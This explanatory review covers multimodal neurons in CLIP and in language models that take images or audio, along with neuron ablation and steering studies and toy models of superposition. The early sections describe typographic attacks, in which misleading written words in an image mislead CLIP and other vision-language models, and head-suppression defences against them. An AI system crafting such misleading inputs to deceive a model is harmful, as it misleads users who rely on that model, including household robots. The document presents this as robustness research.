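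When captions define the categories, CLIP can make the same kind of mistake without using the written word's meaning. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP with the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of a different colour. Using captions about the ink, CLIP chose the right colour for all 10 images in which word and ink agreed, but for only 18 of the 90 in which they didn't. When the written word was "zarp", an invented word with no meaning, CLIP chose "zarp" over the ink colour every time. It had apparently matched the letters in the picture to the same letters in the caption. An error caused by a written word is therefore evidence of shared meaning only when that word differs from the category's name, as "trash" differs from "waste container".

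Misleading text also affects models other than early versions of CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which such text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

#### How captions teach CLIP to read

CLIP learned to read without anyone intending to teach it. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the cause in LAION-2B, a public dataset of about two billion captioned images used to train open versions of CLIP. They ran text-recognition software on the images and found writing in 55% of them. In 61% of the images with writing, at least one of the written words also appeared in the caption. The caption of a book cover, for example, often repeats the title.

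In such cases, CLIP can find the right caption by recognizing the words in the image. When Lin and colleagues erased all the writing from images, the average similarity between the images and their captions fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing patches chosen without regard to the writing lowered it only to 0.326.

This also suggests how a multimodal neuron could arise. A comic cover with "spider" printed on it and a photograph of a spider both have to match captions that contain "spider". The image encoder must therefore give the two pictures similar embeddings, and it could do so with a neuron that responds to both.

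Lin and colleagues trained new models on image-caption pairs in which the caption repeated words visible in the image. These models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability to classify ordinary photographs. The source dataset probably has more text in its images than OpenAI's own training set did, because its creators used CLIP to discard pairs with low similarity, and CLIP's similarity score is higher when the caption is written in the image.

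### Separating reading from seeing

Later work has traced where in the network the processing of written words and pictured objects converges. Most of it uses versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. In addition to the image patches, the encoder has one extra position, the class token, which collects information from the patches. The class token's final state becomes the image's embedding.

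Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of each layer. They trained some to recognise objects in photographs and tested them on the written names of the same objects, and did the reverse with others. In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, object recognition improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and word recognition from about 60%. Transfer between photographs and words began to rise noticeably only after 90%.

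A match between a photograph and a word might still depend on spelling, so Karki and colleagues also used 90 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house". In CLIP's early and middle layers, a photograph of a horse was about equally similar to both written words. It was more similar to "horse" only in the deepest layers. This fits the location of the Spider-Man neuron in the last convolutional layer, although that neuron belongs to a different kind of encoder.

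Two models of similar size that learned from the same images without captions never developed this link. Captions aren't strictly necessary, though. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv3, a family of image models trained without captions or labels on pictures that include writing. They drew about 1,500 words on photographs and measured which words had similar representations. In the two largest models, a country's capital was among the ten words nearest to the country's name in 60% of cases, compared with 55% for a small CLIP model. The representations of words also aligned with those of the objects they name.

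The same test shows that spelling still strongly affects CLIP. For "porsche", the three nearest words in the small CLIP model were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". A word's ten nearest neighbours included a synonym in 20% of cases and a word that differed by one letter in 85%.

#### Switching off the reading

If information about written words reaches the class token by its own route, it should be possible to block that route without impairing object recognition. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the route in CLIP's attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which work independently.

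In CLIP, a few attention heads in the second half of the network direct an unusually large share of their attention from the class token to patches containing text. In the smallest model, the attention of a single head could distinguish images with added text from ordinary ones with an ROC area of 0.89. Some of the ordinary images classified as having added text contained watermarks or copyright notices.

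Hufe and colleagues then went through the heads in order, starting with those that attended most to text, and stopped each one from writing to the class token if doing so helped. They continued as long as accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one percentage point. They blocked at most 10.1% of a model's heads. This raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by up to 22 points on a version of ImageNet and by up to 31 points on photographs of real objects with labels attached.

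This method needs labelled images to choose the heads. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, avoided most of this labelling by using a sparse autoencoder-like network to break down the output of each head separately. In some heads, most of the resulting features responded to similar-looking objects, while in others most responded to images with nothing in common except writing. Liu and colleagues suppressed only the clearest text heads and left the many intermediate ones alone. The table gives the average object-recognition accuracy, in percent, over five CLIP models.

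| Intervention | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 (real misleading labels) | Disentangling (real misleading labels) | Synthetic misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Heads chosen by attention to text | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by their features | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| The same, only when a head is unusually active | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 76.2 |

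CLIP can therefore lose much of its sensitivity to writing and still recognise objects almost as well. These experiments measured classification, so the effect on individual multimodal neurons remains unknown. If a neuron like the one for Spider-Man receives information about the word and the costume by separate routes, blocking the text heads should remove its response to the word but not to the costume. This would be easy to test in CLIP, but there is no equivalent experiment in patients.

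The intervention also protects only the class token. The patches still carry information about the text, and many systems that connect an image encoder to a language model also use the patches, so misleading words can still reach the language model.

### What a single CLIP neuron contributes

The Trump neuron's responses don't show how much CLIP depends on it. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) investigates how neurons in the feed-forward blocks of CLIP's transformer encoders affect its output. A neuron's direct effect, the part of its contribution to the final embedding that doesn't pass through other layers, is negligible for these neurons. Its indirect effect, the total change in the output from ablating it, is also uninformative because CLIP stores concepts redundantly and its later layers partly compensate for the loss.

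The researchers therefore isolated a third quantity, the second-order effect, which is the effect a neuron has through the later attention heads alone. When they replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 (of 12) with averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations altogether removed their whole effect but left accuracy higher, at 52.3%, because the later layers could compensate.

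Each neuron's second-order effect mattered for less than 2% of images. Medial temporal units respond to a similar share of pictures (1–3%), but the CLIP figure measures influence rather than activity, and a neuron may still be active for many images it doesn't noticeably influence.

Within that 2%, the images often had little in common. Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron with a short list of words whose text embeddings, added together, approximated its effect. One neuron's list included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and its images showed both boats and cars. To test whether such overlaps affect classification, the researchers generated pictures of one thing with added elements that shared neurons with another. Out of 100 pictures of dogs made this way, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer. When the researchers chose the neurons at random, the average was 0.3.

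They present polysemantic neurons as typical, whereas Goh and colleagues classified only 18% of their sample as polysemantic. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Goh and colleagues looked at the last convolutional layer of an older design, and the other study looked mostly at layers 8 to 10 of a transformer. The studies also used different criteria, and a person looking at a neuron's top images may see one theme where a list of words suggests several.

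### CLIP and activity in the hippocampus

The comparison with concept cells led some neuroscientists to ask whether CLIP as a whole resembles the hippocampus. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2022) used existing brain scans of five people who had each seen 50 images 35 times.

Choksi and colleagues compared relationships between images, because a voxel, the smallest volume that a scanner measures, can't be matched directly to an artificial neuron. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of images, they calculated how different the two activity patterns were in the hippocampus and how different they were in the network. If a cat and a dog produce similar patterns in both, and a cat and a car produce different patterns in both, the two sets of differences will correlate.

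They did this for CLIP and 14 other models, some trained only on images, some only on text and some on both. As a group, the multimodal models matched the hippocampus significantly better than the image models or the language models did. But CLIP did not differ significantly from a similar network trained only on images, the comparison that had prompted the study.

The hippocampal signal was very weak. Averaged over the whole region, the differences between images in one person's scans barely correlated with those in another's (0.012, not distinguishable from zero). The researchers therefore kept only the 30 most strongly activated voxels, which gave a more consistent signal. The multimodal models explained as much of this signal as any model could, but that is less impressive because there was so little to explain. Comparing groups of models also doesn't make up for having scans from only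 five people.

Even a strong match would provide little evidence about concept cells, because scanners can't single them out. The participants saw only pictures of ordinary objects, so the study also didn't test whether a picture and its name evoke similar activity.

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) recorded from electrodes inside people's brains while they watched films, which combine pictures and speech. At some sites, models trained on images and text predicted the recordings better than image models, language models or a simple combination of the two, and models trained the way CLIP was did best. Each electrode records the combined activity of many neurons, so the recordings can show where the brain combines vision and language but can't show whether any single neuron responds to both. To find that out, researchers would have to record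 single cells and show the same photographs and written names to the patient and to CLIP.

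## Shared neurons in language models that take images or audio

CLIP's image encoder can process a written word only as an image. Language models that accept images or sound allow a test closer to the one with Oprah Winfrey's spoken name, because these models encode typed text and pictures separately and then process both with the same neurons. An experimenter can give such a model a photograph of a horse, then the typed word "horse", and compare which neurons respond.

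### Attaching an encoder to a text model

The usual way to build such a model is to join two networks that already exist. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the steps. An image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, v. The language model can't use this list directly, so a small adapter converts it into a list as long as a token's embedding:

p = adapter(v)

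The adapter can be as simple as one matrix multiplication. The language model then receives the converted patches followed by the embeddings of the words in the prompt, and processes the whole sequence as if it were text:

p₁, p₂, …, e₁, e₂, …

During training, the model predicts each token of a picture's caption from the picture and the tokens before it. As with CLIP, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, here summed over the tokens. In the simplest version, training changes only the adapter's weights, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Audio encoders attach in much the same way, with short stretches of sound in place of image patches.

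A frozen language model is a good test of whether text neurons can serve another modality. All its neurons learned their weights from text, and training the adapter can't create a new neuron for pictures of horses. If a neuron responds to a picture of a horse and makes the word "horse" more likely, the adapter must be activating a neuron that formed during text training. Many newer models also adjust the language model's weights while training on images or sound. A shared neuron in one of these models is weaker evidence of reuse, because the later training may have produced it.

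### A text-only model that captions pictures

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reported the first such neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. They studied GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that was trained only on text. They connected it to BEIT, an image encoder trained only on pictures, through a single linear layer trained on captioned pictures. They compare this to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew only by touch.

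GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. To find the ones that mattered for a caption, the researchers took its first noun and calculated a score for every neuron at each image patch:

attribution = z × (∂y / ∂z)

Here z is the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity, and y is the noun's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose z is 2, and raising it slightly raises the logit by half as much. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which estimates how far the logit would fall if z were zero. The estimate is exact only if the logit changes linearly with z, but a single backward pass computes this estimate for every neuron.

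The researchers also identified the tokens each neuron promotes by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that produces the logits. One neuron in layer 14 responds to the parts of pictures that show horses, and the tokens it promotes include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Many other neurons promote punctuation or fragments of words. The researchers counted a neuron as interpretable if at least seven of its ten most strongly promoted tokens were English words of three or more letters, and about half of the high-scoring neurons met this standard. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10.

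Schwettmann and colleagues then ablated the neurons with the highest attribution scores for each picture. Removing 6,400 of them, or 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers left the probability largely unchanged. The captions for three pictures changed as follows.

| Neurons ablated | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
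|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a man and his horse | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave |
| 50 | a man and his horse | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 100 | the soldiers on the road | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake |
| 800 | the soldiers | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak |
| 6,400 | the soldiers | a tiger | a girl in the water |

The horse disappeared from the first caption, while other animals replaced the dog and cat, perhaps because neurons for related concepts were still working. Disabling as many as 6,400 random neurons changed none of these three captions.

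The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose the neurons for supporting that noun for that picture. Removing them was almost bound to lower the noun's probability, and random neurons are an easy comparison to beat. A harder test would be to find horse neurons with one set of pictures, ablate them, and then check captions for new pictures of both horses and dogs. The supplement reports a test on new pictures that measured activation without ablating any neurons. Neurons selected for one of ten categories responded most to new pictures of that category.

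These neurons are called "multimodal" because they respond to a picture and promote a word. The procedure doesn't test whether they also respond when the word appears in the input, as concept cells do for a written name. When the model reads text, a neuron that promotes "horse" may well fire just before the word, after "she saddled her", and not at the word itself.

#### How much the adapter translates

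Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from picture to language happens inside the language model. As evidence, they listed the five token embeddings closest to each image patch converted by the adapter. The words fitted the picture no better than the words closest to random vectors.

Krojer and colleagues found that this comparison misses much of the meaning. They instead compared the patches with the language model's activations for words in about three million captions, taken at several layers. The closest match for a patch showing a tall building, for example, was "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 judged a patch interpretable if at least one of its five closest words fitted it. On average across 15 models and all the layers tested, 68% of patches passed, compared with 32% using token embeddings and 24% using the logit lens, which treats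 a layer's activations as if they were the model's final output.

The standard is lenient, because a word for something elsewhere in the picture also counts, but it was the same for all three methods. The adapter's outputs for image patches were most similar to the middle-layer representations of words, such as those in layers 8 to 16, rather than to the input embeddings. The adapter therefore seems to do more of the translation than the 2023 study suggested, at least in newer models.

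### Sorting neurons by modality

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Xu, Lan and colleagues sorted all the feed-forward neurons in two larger systems by the type of input that activated them. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through each model and kept the 50 that activated each neuron most. An example counted as visual if more than four image patches strongly activated the neuron, and as text if more than two text tokens did. An example that met both conditions counted as multimodal instead. The table shows the share of neurons for which more than 80% of the examples were of one type.

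| | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward neurons | 352,256 | 458,752 |
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Little response to either | 5.7% | 12.8% |

About 19,000 neurons in LLaVA are multimodal by this standard, but roughly 70% of the neurons in each model don't fall clearly into any group. The clearest multimodal neurons are more common in later layers, while the clearest visual and text neurons are more common in early and middle layers.

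Under the sorting rule, a multimodal neuron must respond to both modalities, but not necessarily to the same concept in both. Xu and colleagues observed that the concepts usually matched. One neuron, for example, responded to aeroplanes and airports in both pictures and text. Another responded to both doughnuts and carrots. To test how well a short description captures a neuron, they had GPT-4o write a description based on five examples that strongly activated the neuron. GPT-4o then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on text, and an image-segmentation program predicted its activations on pictures. For multimodal neurons in LLaVA, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was only 0.235.

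A more basic problem is that each text described the picture the model had just processed. Attention carries information from the image patches to the words, so a neuron that is active at the word "doughnuts" may be responding to the doughnuts in the picture. To show that the neuron responds to the word itself, the experimenter has to present the word without the picture.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

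The studies above look for individual neurons, but *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) considers a model's activations as a whole. It suggests that a language model represents inputs with similar meanings in similar ways in its intermediate layers, even if one is a picture or a sound and the other is text. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines information from the separate senses. Researchers record concept cells in a different region.

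The hypothesis predicts that

similarity(photo of a dog, "a dog") > similarity(photo of a dog, "a car")

Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 captioned photographs in two models, LLaVA and Chameleon. They measured the cosine similarity between activations at each layer and found that it was higher for a photograph and its own caption than the average for mismatched pairs. They found the same for 1,000 sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking" in SALMONN, a model that takes audio. CLIP's training rewards this similarity directly, but these models had learned only to predict what comes next.

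Their interventions are stronger evidence, because they show that the shared representation affects the output. The researchers gave Chameleon pictures containing two colours and replaced its activations for one of them with a vector calculated from colour words. At the best layers, the model named both the new colour and the untouched colour correctly in more than 80% of cases. If the vector had simply made the model more likely to say the inserted word, it should have interfered with both colours. In SALMONN, they shifted the activations for an animal's sound towards the name of another animal and asked the model whether the animal was a mammal. The answers moved in the expected direction, although the inserted name was not an answer to the question.

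### Why cosine similarity can hide what is shared

In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues object to measuring similarity over all activations at once, because some neurons are highly active whatever the input and can dominate the result.

Suppose a model has three neurons. The first always has an activation of 10, the second responds to dogs and the third to cats.

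| Input | Activations |
|---|---|
| Sound of a dog | (10, 2, 0) |
| The text "dog" | (10, 2, 0) |
| The text "cat" | (10, 0, 2) |

The cosine similarity between the sound of a dog and the text "dog" is 1. The similarity between that sound and the text "cat" is 100/104 = 0.96, although the only neuron they both activate is the one that is always active. Without that neuron, the similarities would be 1 and 0.

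To measure the problem in real models, the researchers built a table for each set of labels, such as five emotions. For emotions, each row was an emotion heard in a voice, each column was an emotion described in text, and each cell held the cosine similarity between the two. They then calculated how much of the variation in the table came from matching labels, such as an angry voice with a description of anger. The rest came from noise or from labels that were similar to everything. They did the same with a table of how many neurons each pair of labels shared, using a method described below. Each cell in the table here gives the share of variation that came from matching labels, first for cosine similarity and then for shared neurons.

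| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 8.7%, 70% | 9.7%, 67% | 0.07%, 9% |
| Emotion | 0.9%, 25% | 1.1%, 45% | 1.6%, 52% |
| Speaker's gender | 0.2%, 76% | under 0.01%, 69% | 1.9%, 92% |
| Spoken language | 0.2%, 55% | 0.4%, 59% | 0.06%, 10% |

The neuron figure is much higher in every case, though the figures for gender mean the least because they come from tables with only four cells. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who subtracted the similarity of mismatched pairs and still found a difference, because a small share of the variation can be real. The criticism is that cosine similarity makes the shared part look negligible and can't show which neurons carry it.

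The comparison also changes two things at once. The neuron method looks at individual neurons and first subtracts each neuron's average for the other labels, whereas the cosine figures use raw activations. That subtraction alone would remove the constant neuron in the example above. Calculating cosine similarity after the same subtraction would show how much of the improvement comes from looking at individual neurons.

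### Finding neurons shared by a sound and its description

Lin and colleagues gave the models 500 audio clips for each of the four attributes, which have 24 labels in total. They also wrote five short descriptions for each label, such as "The speaker feels angry." The models processed the clips and descriptions separately, which avoids the problem that arises when text follows a picture of the same thing.

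The method has four steps.

1. Average each neuron's activation over the audio tokens of a clip, and then over all the clips with the same label. Do the same for the descriptions.
2. Subtract the neuron's mean for the other labels, separately for audio and for text:

   distinctiveness(angry) = average(angry) − mean of the averages for the other labels

3. List the k neurons with the highest distinctiveness for audio, and the k highest for text, counting all layers together.
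4. Keep the neurons on both lists.

Suppose a neuron's mean activation is 5 for angry voices and 1, 2, 1 and 0 for the other four emotions, which average 1. Its distinctiveness for anger is 5 − 1 = 4. Another neuron averages 50 for angry voices and also 50 across the other emotions, so its distinctiveness is 0 despite its high activation. The measure only compares labels in the set, so a neuron that responds more strongly to anger than to the other four emotions might respond even more strongly to barking dogs.

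#### What a Jaccard index of 0.121 means

To measure the overlap between the two lists, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For emotions in DeSTA2.5-Audio, with k = 100, it averaged 0.121. If x neurons are on both lists, then 200 − x are on at least one, so

x / (200 − x) = 0.121

x = 24.2 / 1.121 ≈ 22

About 22 of the 100 neurons on each list are therefore shared. DeSTA2.5-Audio uses the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, or 458,752 in total. Two random lists of 100 would share on average

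100 × 100 / 458,752 ≈ 0.022 neurons

The real overlap is about a thousand times larger than expected by chance. But some neurons may vary a lot with any emotional content and so appear on many lists, which would raise the overlap above chance even when the emotions differ. Mismatched labels, such as angry voices and descriptions of sadness, are therefore a better comparison. Their average index was 0.074, or about 14 shared neurons, so matching the emotion adds only about eight neurons.

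Those eight are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the correct pairing of the five kinds of voice with the five kinds of description produced a larger gap between matched and mismatched overlap than any of the other 119 possible pairings. The gap was also significant in the other eight combinations of model and attribute that the researchers could test this way. The gap was largest for animal sounds in Audio Flamingo 3, where matched labels shared about 42 neurons out of 100 and mismatched labels shared about 18.

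### Steering with text and switching neurons off

If the shared neurons matter, changing them according to text should change what the model reports about a sound. To steer a model towards "happy" while it processed a sad voice, Lin and colleagues shifted each shared neuron for "happy":

new activation = old activation + λ × (text average for happy − text average for sad)

They tried values of λ from 0.5 to 5 and compared the results with those from five random sets of the same number of neurons. The three models gave 72 combinations of model and label. In 42 of them, the shared neurons raised the rate of target answers significantly more than the random sets did.

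The clearest example is "happy" in Qwen2.5-Omni, where steering could make the model give that answer for every silent recording, compared with 20% without steering and 45% with the best random set. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, so making the word "happy" more likely would not have been enough. The effect was weaker but remained when the researchers changed activations only at the audio tokens, which makes it less likely that steering worked just by disrupting the question.

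Random neurons are again a weak comparison. The researchers selected the shared neurons partly because their text averages differ strongly between labels, so the formula changes their activations by a large amount. A typical random neuron's averages barely differ, so the same λ hardly changes its activation. Steering neurons that were on the text list but not the audio list would be a better control, since their activations would change by a similar amount.

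To test whether the models need these neurons, the researchers combined the shared neurons for all the labels of an attribute, deactivated them by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy on that attribute and on the other three. They repeated this with larger and larger sets by increasing k. The first number in each cell is how many neurons they had to deactivate before accuracy on the target attribute fell by more than 10% and stayed down. The second is the number for the other attributes.

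| | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sound | 1,745, 36,014 | 984, 123,275 | 5,973, 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618, 71,812 | 5,862, 180,203 | 10,336, 26,763 |
| Speaker's gender | 1,255, 264,115 | 74,073, 251,664 | 317, 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817, 107,461 | 19,538, 102,782 | 5,430, 5,430 |

Performance on the target attribute declined first in 10 of the 12 cases. One of the ten, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, is doubtful because when the researchers repeatedly resampled the test clips, the target declined first in only 39% of the samples. In each of the other nine cases, it declined first in at least 90%.

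The researchers also deactivated the neurons most specific to each attribute in audio, whether or not they were on the text list. This did about as much damage as deactivating the same number of shared neurons, although many of the shared neurons were much less specific to the attribute in audio. This suggests that specificity to an attribute in both text and audio is a good sign that a neuron matters.

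These sets are much larger than those in the overlap analysis, where Qwen2.5-Omni had roughly 30 shared neurons per emotion at k = 100, or at most about 150 for all five emotions. Accuracy did not show a lasting drop of 10% until 1,618 neurons were switched off. Even with lists of 4,000 neurons per modality, emotion accuracy fell by only 18.6% of its original value. The model can evidently recognise most emotions without the neurons at the top of both lists.

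To check whether the neurons merely responded to the label's name, Lin and colleagues replaced "angry" with "furious", "happy" with "joyful" and so on in the same model, then searched for the shared neurons again. A neuron tuned only to the word "angry" would have dropped out, but about two thirds of each set stayed the same. Deactivating the new sets did nearly as much damage as deactivating the original ones.

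#### The model with a frozen language model

The language model in DeSTA2.5-Audio was kept frozen, while those in the other two models were trained further on audio and text. DeSTA2.5-Audio is therefore the best of the three for testing whether neurons trained on text can also process sound without further training. Its results were the weakest. Steering worked for 7 of its 24 labels, compared with 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in Audio Flamingo 3. The only two cases in which deactivation was not selective were also in DeSTA2.5-Audio.

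Steering succeeded for only one of the eight languages, perhaps partly because this model receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. A French transcript shows that the speaker is using French, so the model doesn't need to work out the language from the sound. But transcripts can't explain the weak results for animals, because 94% of those clips produced no transcript. Those results may be weak because the weights were frozen or because this model uses Llama while the others use Qwen, but three models are too few to separate these explanations.

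A language model can still reuse some of its neurons for images or audio when its weights are frozen. DeSTA2.5-Audio shared more neurons between matched labels than mismatched ones for every attribute, and steering worked for four of its five emotions. For gender, deactivating 317 neurons, the smallest number in the table, impaired the target attribute. GPT-J, also frozen, could still use its neurons to caption pictures. Adjusting the language model's weights may strengthen connections that the adapter can already use.

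### The neurons that are not shared

The audio and text lists share 22 neurons, and each has 78 that the other lacks. Some of the audio neurons may respond to loudness or pitch, which a written sentence such as "The speaker feels angry" doesn't have. Some of the text neurons may respond to the wording.

A neuron counted as "not shared" may still respond to both modalities. For example, one that ranks 50th for audio and 101st for text misses the cutoff by one place. The rankings also depend on five short sentences per label, and replacing one word in each changed about a third of the shared set. The true amount of sharing could therefore be higher than 22%, but the figure doesn't support the idea that a model uses one common set of neurons for anger in speech and in text.

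Some studies report much more sharing because they look at neurons with more general functions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, compared a text model with a related model that takes images while both solved mathematical problems. Of the 6,312 neurons that were important in at least one model, 4,703 were important in both, a Jaccard index of 0.745. But most of these "neurons" were parts of the attention blocks, and the researchers selected only those that mattered for every problem. Neurons that a model uses all the time are more likely to be shared across modalities than neurons for one emotion or one animal.

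A model can also use different neurons for the same task in different modalities. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested this in three models that take images, using five tasks, each in picture and text form. One task asked for a fact about a person or landmark, shown in a photograph or named in text. For each form, the researchers found a small set of neurons and attention heads that was enough to recover more than 80% of the model's performance.

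On average, the picture and text versions shared only 18% of these components, after correcting for chance. The overlap was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or its text equivalent, 12% at the question and 38% at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Yet when Nikankin and colleagues swapped the components for the question or the answer between the two versions, the models worked almost as well, which means that different neurons were performing equivalent functions. Swapping the components that processed the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level seen with random components.

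The activations for a picture became more similar to those for the matching text in later layers, after the model had passed much of the picture's information to the question's tokens. When the researchers copied the later activations back into earlier layers, accuracy on the picture tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. For facts about people and landmarks, the gain was at most 2.4 points, so converting a photograph into a text-like form earlier is probably not enough to recognise the person in it.

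Of these studies, only the audio study measures how individual neurons respond to each modality separately, and its labels are broad categories such as "angry" and "dog". A closer counterpart to the Oprah Winfrey experiment would present one model with photographs, typed names and spoken names of many people. Experimenters could choose neurons by their response to photographs, as researchers do with patients, and then present the names alone.

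## Why some concepts get a neuron of their own and most do not

Goh and colleagues found a neuron for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined, but none for Jennifer Aniston. A network has far fewer neurons than there are people, places and things in its training data, so most concepts have to share neurons. This does not explain why any concept gets its own neuron, or which concepts do.

### Three features in two neurons

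Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network squeezes a list of features into a shorter list of neuron values and then tries to recover the original list:

recovered features = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, W holds one direction for each feature, and b is a constant added to each result.

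Suppose a network has two neurons for three features, "horse", "piano" and "volcano". Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and b is zero. The network can space the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

- horse: (1, 0)
- piano: (−0.5, 0.87)
- volcano: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a picture by adding up the directions of the features in it. To recover a feature, it multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. A ReLU then turns any negative sum into zero. A picture of only a horse sets the neurons to (1, 0). The sum for "horse" is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the sums for "piano" and "volcano" are both −0.5, which become zero.

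| Features in the picture | Neuron values | Recovered horse, piano, volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Horse and piano | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature intact. It recovers two together at half strength, and all three cancel out, so a picture containing all three produces the same output as an empty one. This effect of one stored feature on another is called interference.

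Interference adds little error if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, exactly two appear in about 3 pictures in 10,000, and all three in one in a million. The table compares the average squared error, summed over the three features, for three ways of using the two neurons. In the middle column, "piano" and "volcano" point in opposite directions along one neuron and cancel only when both are present.

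| Chance that each feature is present | Volcano not stored | Horse has a neuron, piano and volcano share one | All three share both neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |

(A trained network would also adjust the constants and the lengths of the directions, which would change the top row most.)

Sharing doesn't reduce the error at 50%, but it cuts it at least fiftyfold at 1%. Sharing everything is then slightly better than giving "horse" its own neuron, but only because all three features count equally. If errors about horses matter ten times as much, the weighted error at 1% is still 0.0002 in the middle column but rises to 0.0006 in the last one. It is then better to give "horse" its own neuron and let the other two features share.

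Elhage and colleagues had networks learn the directions in training and found the same kinds of solution. Each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented the four most important as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The switch from one solution to another was abrupt.

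Their mathematics explains why the nonlinearity is essential. For a network without a ReLU, the loss is approximately

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, Wᵢ is its direction, and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, the extra overlap always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With one, a negative overlap does no harm when only one feature is present, as in the horse example. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. A slightly negative b can remove small positive overlaps too.

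Larger networks have much more room for this. A thousand neurons allow only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

This does not yet explain why a feature would line up with a single neuron. Rotating all the network's directions by 45 degrees leaves every recovered value unchanged, because recovery depends only on the directions' lengths and the angles between them. "Horse" then points along (0.71, 0.71), so neither neuron represents it alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that, unlike the neurons in this example, a feed-forward neuron has its own nonlinearity, which sets its axis apart from other directions and makes features more likely to align with it. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, which may be why random directions in BERT's layer outputs looked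 as meaningful as single coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their features were artificial and independent of one another, whereas in real data, concepts such as horses and saddles tend to appear together.

### Holding several things in memory at once

Sharing neurons works less well when features often occur together. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) use this problem to argue for selective neurons in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*. They use "superposition" to mean that several items are active at the same time, not that several features are stored in the same neurons.

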